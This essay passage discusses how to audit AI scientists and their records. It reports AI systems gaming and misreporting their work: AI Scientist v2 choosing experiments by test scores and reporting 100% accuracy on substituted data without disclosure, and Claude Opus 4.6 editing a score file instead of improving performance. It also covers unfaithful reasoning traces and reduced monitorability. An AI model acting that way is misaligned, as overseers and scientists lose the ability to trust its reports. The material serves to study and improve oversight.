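A formal correction followed in 2026, according to the reference list of *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers examined the new analysis. They confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, but the patterns for the other four could also have come from known compounds. They removed another compound from the paper because it had been in A-Lab's training data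 by mistake. They explained that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

The 36 confirmations don't refute the critics, because the corrected paper counts a target as made if A-Lab produced either the ordered version or a partly disordered one. A disordered compound that chemists already knew can therefore count as a success. The builders have defended the claim that A-Lab usually identified its main product correctly but have mostly given up the claim that the products were discoveries. The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and "inorganic" has since replaced "novel". The claim that A-Lab discovered 41 novel compounds remains in a one-line summary in the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper.

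The dispute supports the reply to Muggleton's warning, since outsiders found errors in a robot scientist's published work and the builders eventually corrected it. But A-Lab was an unusually favourable case, because a famous result in *Nature* attracted specialists willing to go through its data. Most machine-made papers will not attract that scrutiny. The same type of error can also happen again. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* cites a 2026 paper by Juelsholt whose title says that MatterGen, a Microsoft program that proposes new materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

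### Faults that a paper can hide

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University investigated how much more an auditor can find with the full record than with the paper alone. They tested two AI scientists that write machine learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the results that happen to look best.

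They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes, for example that a string is acceptable if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. Machine-learning researchers normally divide such data into three sets. They train a program on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, and keep the test set for a single measurement at the end.

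Picking results by their test scores defeats the purpose of the final test, like taking an exam five times and reporting only the best mark. To check whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each one five finished experiments and let it choose the most promising. They then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score and vice versa. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the swap, but chose it in 49 per cent of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

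To test whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory had trained on the test data, researchers randomly mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test cases. A program that knew the rule perfectly would then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score would suggest a leak. Neither system had trained on the test data. But in five of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those runs it reported an accuracy of 100 per cent. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the change. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

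Some of the systems' choices were careless rather than self-serving. Agent Laboratory was offered 20 benchmarks and picked the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever order they were listed in. But The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest group of benchmarks when it could see the best previous scores, and 18 per cent when it could not. When Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures of success, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the more flattering measure.

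They then built a set of 200 research projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. Where a fault was rare or absent, they planted it by editing the code and the logs. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written rules for recognising each fault.

| Fault | Auditor's accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
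| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking the best-looking results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. With the logs and code, it found 78 per cent of the faults but also wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. The logs help because a paper that reports one good result can look the same whether the system ran one experiment or 50, and only the log contains the other 49. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every machine-generated paper.

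Human readers might do better or worse than Gemini. They might notice a suspicious result that none of the rules covers, but they would also tire of reading logs. The auditor also had two advantages that a reader of a real record would lack. It knew which fault to look for, and when the researchers planted a leak in the code they changed the logs to agree with it. A log that left out the fault, or described it as something harmless, would have been much harder to audit. (The written reasoning of a language model raises this problem in particular.)

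### A link for every claim

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 leave behind plans, code and results for each trial, but a reader has to work out which of these supports a given sentence in the paper. Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, writes reports in which every statement cites either a published paper or a notebook containing the analysis. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the system takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. It runs many agents at once, some analysing data and others searching the literature, and collects their findings in a shared store. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, after which Kosmos writes three or four reports.

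To find out how many of these statements are true, the company gave 102 of them, taken from three reports, to independent scientists, who tried to reproduce each one with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They judged 79.4 per cent accurate. The rate was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent for those that interpreted the two together. These percentages imply that the sample contained only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate for interpretations could easily be 40 or 75 per cent.

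The scientists did not see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited, which made their judgement more independent. But the audit therefore measured how often Kosmos is right and did not test whether its links help people notice when it is wrong. To test that, the company could give half of the scientists the links and compare how many false statements each group catches.

Links probably help least with interpretations, where Kosmos makes the most mistakes. In one run, it analysed data from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled down, and found signs that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then concluded from a lack of correlation in the data that the cells were not making new ones. But the data gave only the amount of each substance at one moment, which doesn't show how fast it was being made, just as the depth of the water in a bath doesn't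 show how fast it is flowing in and out. A reader who followed the link might find a correct calculation, and would need to know some biochemistry to realise that it could not support the conclusion, as Mitchener and colleagues themselves point out.

The links make evidence faster to find, but there is still a lot to read. A run produces three or four reports, each of which makes about 25 claims and draws on the work of eight or nine agents. At the audit's error rate, about 15 to 20 of a run's claims would be false. The company estimates that a person needs two hours to do a data analysis of this kind. If checking one takes as long, an expert would need one or two working weeks to check what Kosmos produced in 12 hours. Just reading its 1,500 papers, at the company's estimate of 15 minutes each, would take more than two months.

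Researchers may also be unable to check a finding by running Kosmos again. Adam's search for candidate genes should give the same answer every time, but separate runs of Kosmos may produce different discoveries. If a second run doesn't repeat a finding, the finding may be wrong, or Kosmos may have explored something else the second time.

### Experts reject two machine-made papers

The faults in the Carnegie Mellon study were procedural, and a written rule could describe each of them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of a whole piece of research, which is harder to put in a rule. They chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's main question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days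 and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few possible warning signs inside the model, found none that worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such sign exists. Those few failures don't rule out other signs, and Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers who had worked on the question, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

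Nguyen could see this mistake by reading the paper, although Gemini had done no better than chance when it had only a paper. The Carnegie Mellon faults concerned facts that a paper could leave out, such as the number of experiments behind a result. This mistake was a bad inference in the paper itself, and somebody who had spent months on the same question could recognise it. The agent's AI reviewer had raised nearly the same objection, that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics did not prove the general claim. But it listed such objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

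Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' code and their exchanges with the language model to find out why the research had gone wrong. In the other project, about the personalities that language models adopt, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. Neither started again, even though its reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and more than half of its model budget remained.

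Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented data in the papers. They found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. No one could have learned this from the papers alone. Logs can therefore help to clear research of suspicion as well as reveal problems, provided that the people reading them would have noticed a hidden experiment if there had been one.

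Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew a machine had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without human help, and the team admits that people who read logs may see the failures they expect. The team repeated one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in most of the same ways. They also released the logs so others could check their reading, but held back the detailed logs for the project whose human-written paper was still private.

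### The arithmetic of an audit

Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each review needed an expert on the question and days of work. Ordinary peer review is faster but less dependable. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. When two of the conference's committees judged the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If machines produce far more papers than experts can check in detail, journals and laboratories will have to choose which records to audit.

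Suppose they choose at random. If a share *q* of all records contains a fault, the probability that at least one of *n* records does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of records have a fault, an audit of 20 has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one faulty record. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, auditors have to read 59 records. This assumes that they recognise every fault. If they notice only half, they have to read 119 for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

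Auditing a random sample of 59 records is a good way to find out whether a system is reliable, but it would leave most of the faulty records in the literature. If auditors who are good at spotting faults find none, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are faulty. But if 50 of 1,000 records were faulty, the sample would contain only about three of them. The other 47 would remain in circulation, and scientists might build on them.

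A language model could help choose which records people read. If it worked as well as Gemini did with the logs and code, it would flag about 39 of the 50 faulty records and wrongly flag 285 of the 950 sound ones. Experts who read all 324 flagged records could find up to 39 faulty ones, compared with up to about 16 if they read 324 records chosen at random. But about seven in eight flagged records would be sound, and readers who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. Running a separate check for each of the four faults would produce more false alarms.

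If one defect affects all of a system's papers, nobody has to find the faulty records one at a time, because the developers can repair the system and treat all its earlier results with suspicion. The AI Scientist v2, for example, uses test scores when it selects experiments, so any paper it writes may be affected. Luo and colleagues discovered this by swapping the scores and watching the system's choices change, rather than by reading many records. For defects of this kind, experiments on the system can be more informative than its logs.

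### Where the checkers come from

All of these audits depended on people who had learned their subject by doing the work themselves. The chemists who criticised A-Lab knew how compounds with similar metals behave. Nguyen could judge the agent's paper because he and his colleagues had spent months on the question. If an agent had handled the question from the start, nobody would have had that experience, and the review would have been weaker. *auto-psych* warns that automation may take away the work that young scientists train on, and this warning is more pressing because audits depend on that training.

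Rietveld refinement is one skill that chemists could lose. Ceder accepted that people can do it better than A-Lab's software, and his team had to reanalyse the patterns by hand for the correction. Chemists improve at it partly by working through many routine samples, which are the ones a laboratory would hand to a machine first. Those who then check only the difficult cases may lack the practice they need to do it well.

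Chemists have always used computers for Rietveld refinement and could still notice a bad fit. The important skill is judging whether the result makes chemical sense, and people might learn that without doing every refinement themselves. The Carnegie Mellon study used research projects with known faults planted in them, which suggests a way to teach this skill. Students could practise on such projects and find out at once what they had missed. They could see more faults in a month than in years of ordinary research, although only the kinds their teachers had thought of.

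The A-Lab dispute and the two rejected papers don't show whether researchers who train with such systems can catch errors, because the people who did the checking had trained before the systems were common. A direct test would compare chemists who learned refinement by hand with chemists who learned it by supervising software. Both groups would examine the same diffraction patterns, some with planted errors, without help from the machine. If the second group missed more errors, laboratories would have a reason to keep having students refine some routine samples by hand, even when a machine could do it faster.

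## When the written reasoning is not what produced the hypothesis

The logs of an AI scientist contain code, results and a lot of prose in which the language model appears to explain itself. The code and results show what the system did, but the prose is weaker evidence, because the process it describes may not be the one that produced the hypothesis.

### A derivation and a description

Adam's builders avoided this problem because they could store the search that produced each hypothesis. Without the rat gene in its database, Adam would not have found the three yeast genes it proposed for 2A2OA.

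A language model generates its reasoning trace in the same way as all its other text, one short piece at a time. To choose each piece, it puts everything written so far through a long series of calculations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process as

*c* ~ *M*(· | *x*)

*y* ~ *M*(· | *x*, *c*)

The model *M* generates a trace *c* from the question *x*, and then generates the answer *y* from both the question and the trace. The symbol ~ means that the model draws from a range of possible texts, some more likely than others. The trace can influence the answer, but it makes no difference if the question alone is enough to settle the answer.

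*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a language model's hypotheses as draws of this kind, from a distribution that reflects what the model absorbed in training. Nobody can look up the derivation of such a hypothesis. The trace is readable but may be inaccurate, and people couldn't check it against a record of every number the model calculated because, as with any neural network, that record would be unreadable.

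A trace's faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the process behind the answer, is separate from the quality of its argument. A doctor might recognise measles at a glance and then list the textbook signs in her notes. The list may be correct and complete even though she settled on the diagnosis before thinking of it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators of medical AI have to measure faithfulness separately, because a trace can score well on correctness and completeness without being faithful.

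### The hint test

Researchers usually have no readable copy of a model's true reasoning to compare with the trace. They can, however, add something to the question that they know will influence some answers, and then look for it in the trace. The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
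3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in these cases mention the hint.

A model that switches to C and then gives a purely chemical argument for C has left out something that changed its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that text suggesting a particular answer changed the models' answers considerably, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1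 39 per cent. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader can't take detail as a sign that a trace is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended heavily on the hint:

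| What the hint told the model | Traces that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages also depend on how mentions are counted. Young's main judge, another language model, classified 69.7 per cent of all the traces as mentioning the hint, whereas a combination of keyword rules and three other models classified 82.6 per cent that way. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser standard for counting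 mentions may explain the difference. The test therefore gives better evidence that unfaithful traces are common than of how often they occur.

Young also compared the traces with the models' final answers to users. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Laboratories should keep the trace as well as the polished explanation, even if neither is fully reliable.

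Hints in exam questions are artificial, but scientists follow hints too, such as a colleague's guess or a remark in an old paper. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern holds in research, a trace may leave out the clue that led to a good hypothesis.

Training can raise or lower faithfulness. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary language models do. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites later work in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points and left accuracy unchanged, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the drop.

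### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava think that researchers have read too much into the hint test. A model's answer comes from a huge number of parallel calculations, and any account of them in a few paragraphs has to omit most of them. So a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false.

They tested this idea on three small models by generating 128 traces for each question. They reasoned that if a trace omits the hint only because it is a selective summary, the hint should appear in some of the other traces. The professor's opinion often did. Gemma had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, although the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

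They also replaced traces that failed the hint test with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, so those traces had affected the result despite omitting the hint. For example, the professor's remark may lead the model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. The steps in the trace help produce the answer in such a case, but the reader doesn't learn why the model argued for C.

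The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces matters for understanding how language models work. It is less reassuring to someone auditing a hypothesis, who normally has one trace rather than 16. If that trace omits a decisive part of the reasoning, it may mislead the auditor whether it is incomplete or unfaithful.

### Taking away a premise

A scientist may care less about planted hints than about whether the reasons in the trace affected the hypothesis. She can test this by removing one of the reasons and checking whether the hypothesis changes.

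Suppose a model reads a folder of papers and proposes that blocking a protein, K, would slow the scarring of diseased kidneys. Its trace gives three premises: scarred kidneys contain more K than healthy ones, mice without the gene for K develop less scarring, and chemists already have a molecule that blocks K. The trace describes the mouse study as decisive. This is reasonable, since the extra K in scarred kidneys might be a result of the scarring. The researchers run the model 20 times with the full folder, and it proposes K in 18 runs. They then delete the mouse study and run the model another 20 times, and it again proposes K in 18 runs.

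The proposal evidently doesn't depend on having the mouse study in the folder, so the trace is misleading about what the model needed. But K may still be an excellent target. The mouse study is as good as it was, and people can weigh it for themselves.

The test doesn't show that the model ignored the study, either. The other two premises may have been enough to produce the proposal. The model may also have learned about the mice in training, in which case deleting the paper from the folder would not have removed that knowledge. And the result doesn't show what did produce the proposal. The cause may simply be that K appears in a great many papers about kidneys.

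Further tests can separate these possibilities. The researchers could give K an invented name throughout the folder, which would make it harder for the model to draw on what it already knows. They could remove the premises in pairs, or all together. They could also rewrite the mouse study so that animals without the gene scar just as badly as those with it. If the model still proposes the renamed protein with the same confidence, and explains away the mouse result in its trace, the written argument probably has little influence on the choice.

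Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a test of this type on 100 medical exam questions. One question asks for the diagnosis of a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer the questions and give up to five reasons for each answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer.

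This doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the reasons were false, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good doctor could make it without the silver hair. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one reason at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the reasons mattered. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The low rate at which answers changed is better evidence for their conclusion.

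The opposite failure is a premise that influences the answer but not the trace. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested for this in a small model that forecasts news events from a set of articles. They removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of them. In 107 of those 460, or 23 per cent, the trace changed no more than it would between two runs with identical articles.

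The true rate could be higher or lower. The researchers measured changes in the trace mainly by the overlap of words and characters, which could miss a change from "likely" to "unlikely". They also averaged only three forecasts for each set of articles, so some of the shifts may have been due to chance. When they instead added an invented article, the model usually used its false claim and cited it. The model used the claim without mentioning the article for only 2.5 per cent of questions.

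Sarfati and colleagues then made a larger version of the model answer without first writing a reasoning trace. On 67 per cent of the forecasting questions, its answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A trace is likely to matter more in problems with many dependent steps, where the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later.

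### Evidence other than the trace

Developers can't assume that traces will become more informative as models improve. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people were less able to tell from its trace what it was doing. OpenAI added that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace.

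Astra also uses a looped design, in which the model runs its internal results through the same calculations repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this did not necessarily make Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning people could not read at all.

A laboratory can rely less on traces if it records things the model doesn't have to describe, most usefully code and data. If the claim about K rests on a statistical analysis, a scientist can rerun the code and get the number, whatever the trace contains. But she can't learn from the code why the model chose that analysis, or whether it would have proposed K if the number had come out differently.

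Tool calls are the requests a model sends to other programs, such as to search a database or open a paper. The surrounding software can log them automatically, so the log doesn't depend on the model reporting them accurately. It would show that the model opened the mouse study before proposing K, which would rule out a trace in which the study came up only as an afterthought. But the model may open a paper without relying on it, and anything it learned in training leaves no tool call.

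Records of abandoned ideas are harder to collect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a protocol in which an AI scientist registers each hypothesis with its origin, an initial degree of belief and its eventual fate. A hypothesis can be entirely new, be inspired by an earlier one, refine one or merge several. In three trial tasks, the system registered 10 to 20 hypotheses per task. Every hypothesis with an initial belief above 0.7 ended up supported. According to the paper, the system may have judged well, or it may have failed to test these hypotheses severely.

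An auditor who saw only a final report of the successes could not have raised that doubt. But the model itself writes the entries about its initial beliefs and where each idea came from, so they can be as unfaithful as a trace. They also omit any idea the model never wrote down.

Formal methods can provide the kind of record that Adam had for at least part of the work. Young describes a technique called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. Once the program is written, the recorded steps are the ones that produce the result. But a language model still does the translation, and if it mistranslates the question, the program will answer the wrong one. The question must also be one that someone can express in code, which is easier when asking what dose of a drug to give than when asking whether the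 drug is promising. A Lean proof, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, can be checked without a faithful trace of the reasoning that led to it.

### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also bypass the text and examine the numbers inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for this called the Jacobian lens. At each stage of its calculations, a model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, *h*. The lens translates this list into words:

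lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

*J* is a table of numbers for the estimated effect of a small change in *h* on the last stage of the calculation, at that point in the text and later ones, averaged over 1,000 samples of text. *W* is the model's table for turning the last stage into a score for every word in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that *h* makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

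In a simple example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. A pattern can accompany a calculation without contributing to it, but this change in the answer is what one would expect if Claude was using the pattern as an intermediate step.

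Some other examples are closer to research. When Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, somebody asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. A log of file changes would also have exposed the edit, but the lens gave evidence that the edit wasn't an innocent mistake.

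For K, the lens might show "mouse" and "kidney" just before the model names its target, and researchers could suppress the pattern for "mouse" to see whether the proposal changes. But the lens lists words without showing how they are related. The same list could come from a model that proposed K because of the mouse study or in spite of it. The method also works best for concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and many technical terms don't. Gurnee and colleagues add that some lists make no sense to people.

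The lens also reads only a small part of the model's activity. According to Anthropic, that part covers a few dozen concepts at a time and less than a tenth of the total. The model can do well-practised tasks, such as writing fluent Spanish, without using that part. If years of text about kidney disease have made K an automatic association, the reason for the proposal may never appear in what the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

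Sarfati and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a forecast was correct. When they altered the articles, the classifier's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 84 per cent of cases. The output also moved in most of the cases where the trace had not changed. The classifier can show that something inside the model has changed, but not what the model's reason was, so their name for it, a "lie detector", is too generous. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which scientists who rent a commercial model over the internet don't have.

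### Checking the argument and ignoring its origin

One could object that a trace's faithfulness doesn't matter because, as Duede argues, scientists can justify an idea without knowing how anyone discovered it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends building this separation into AI scientists, with one part generating many diverse hypotheses and another deciding which to accept. On this view, a trace is just a suggested argument, and its faithfulness matters only to people who study how machines think.

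For mathematics this is right. If a proof is valid, no fact that its author left out can make it invalid. Arguments from evidence are different, because an omitted fact can overturn them even when every stated premise is true. Suppose the model compared 40 proteins in healthy and scarred kidneys and reported only K, which passed the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of the 40 had any connection with scarring and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

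1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A reader who repeats the calculation for K will find no mistake in it. To see how little the calculation proves, she has to know about the other 39, which were part of how the model arrived at K.

The same problem arises with papers. A model might find eight studies of K, three favourable and five not, and cite only the favourable ones. Each citation would be accurate. The problem can also arise with traces, if a laboratory runs the model 16 times and stores only the most persuasive trace.

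Automatic logs can show much of this selection even if the reasoning trace is unfaithful, but they don't show selection from memory. If the model learned about all eight studies in training but mentions only three, a new literature search is the only way to find the other five.

Scientists can also get around unreported selection by testing K in a new group of patients. If K has no connection with scarring, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a second time, however many proteins the model tried at first. The objection therefore holds wherever scientists can afford to collect new data. Retesting helps less with a drug target, because the new test may take years and a great deal of money, and the laboratory is reading the model's argument to decide whether to start it.

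People tend to read the written reasoning as a report of what the robot scientist did, even when that reasoning did not produce the hypothesis. A sentence such as "I considered the side effects and found none that were serious" should reassure a reader only if the robot did something like that. Without a log of the searches or the analysis, she can't check whether it did, and she would do better to look into the side effects herself.

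Faithfulness also affects how far a laboratory can trust the model's next proposal. Suppose ten of its targets have turned out well, and its traces give genetic evidence as the reason for choosing each one. If the model really chose them for that reason, it may do equally well with a little-known protein that has the same kind of evidence. But if it chose them because they were already prominent in the literature, its good record gives the laboratory little reason to trust it on the little-known protein. Changing the names and the evidence, and watching what the model proposes, might show which explanation is right, whereas checking the ten arguments would not.

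## Lines of research that neither machines nor people try

Scientists could retest the kidney protein K because a model had proposed it. Another protein might be a better target, but if the model never proposed it, checking the argument for K will not reveal it. Even a complete research record covers only what the system considered. For instance, Adam's record on the gene BCY1 lacks the rival explanation that the gene helps to control other enzymes, because Adam's model could not represent it.

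A machine can miss a line of research because it can't express the hypotheses or because its rule for choosing experiments leads it elsewhere. People could still pursue that research, unless they too have begun to take their questions from the machine's results.

### Hypotheses outside the machine's reach

Suppose that 1,000 different series of chemical reactions, or pathways, could explain how a cell makes some compound, and that a robot scientist's model can express 600 of them. If people choose 50 of the 1,000 independently and at random, they will pick an average of 20 that the model can't express (50 × 400/1,000), but if they choose from the machine's list, they will pick none.

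A single laboratory loses nothing by using the list. If one pathway is correct and all 1,000 are equally likely, 50 random choices have a 5 per cent chance of including it. Fifty choices from the machine's list of 600 have an 8.3 per cent chance if the correct pathway is on the list and no chance if it isn't, which also averages 5 per cent. If the machine can rank its 600 pathways better than chance, the list gives the laboratory better odds. The problem arises only when every laboratory uses the list. After 12 rounds of 50, scientists will have tested all of it, and if the correct pathway is among the other 400, they will still not have found it.

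More data won't help the machine to reach those 400. In Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *H* after a result *E* is

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

If *P*(*H*) is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the result. Leaving a hypothesis out of the model has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

This can also make the machine overconfident about the hypotheses it does have. Suppose a yeast strain without a certain gene grows badly, and there are three possible explanations: the gene encodes one enzyme (A), it encodes another (B), or it controls several enzymes (C). A yes-or-no experiment gives a result that had a probability of 10 per cent under A, 2 per cent under B and 90 per cent under C. A second, independent experiment with the same probabilities gives the same result. One machine starts with A and B equally likely and cannot express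 C. Another starts with a probability of 1 per cent for C and divides the rest equally between A and B.

| | Machine without C | Machine that gives C 1% |
|---|---|---|
| After one result | A 83%, B 17% | A 72%, B 14%, C 13% |
| After two results | A 96%, B 4% | A 37%, B 1%, C 61% |

The first machine assigns A a probability close to 1, although A predicted both results badly. The second ranks C highest after only two results.

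Language models have a milder form of the problem, since they can express almost any hypothesis but are extremely unlikely to propose some of them. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing an idea per request, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the idea will appear at all in 10,000 requests. An idea with a 2 per cent chance would appear about 200 times. A developer can tell the model to avoid ideas it has already produced. If those ideas had made up 90 per cent of its answers and the rest kept their relative chances, each remaining idea would become ten times as likely. The rare one would still have less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in another 10,000 answers.

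### Promising results that end the search

A machine may also give up too soon on a good hypothesis that it can express. Suppose a robot scientist is looking for a catalyst in two families of compounds. Half the compounds in the first family work, compared with 30 per cent in the second. The robot tests two compounds from each family, then always tests compounds from whichever family has the higher success rate so far.

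The first family fails both tests with probability 0.25, and the second has at least one success with probability 0.51. The two events occur together in about one in eight attempts (0.25 × 0.51 ≈ 0.13). The first family's observed success rate is then zero, while the second's will always stay above zero, so the robot never returns to the first family, even though it is the better one.

Adam's selection rule avoided this trap because it favored experiments that separated rival hypotheses, although only for hypotheses in its model. The catalyst robot's record is also more useful than Adam's record on BCY1, because it would show that the robot had dropped a whole family after two failures. A chemist who noticed this could resume the search.

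### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

The best evidence of narrowing comes from human scientists who use AI tools, rather than from robot scientists. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They later updated the work with papers up to 2025, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists it as a 2026 article in *Nature*. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent of the papers, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

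Another program turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together in an imaginary space. Hao and colleagues measured the diameter of the region that each batch of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference was in this direction in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 smaller fields.

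Hao and colleagues looked into why scientists used AI on some topics and not others. The use of AI had almost no connection with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding, but it was linked to the amount of available data. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for instance, often have little data, and the researchers fear that AI draws scientists away from such questions.

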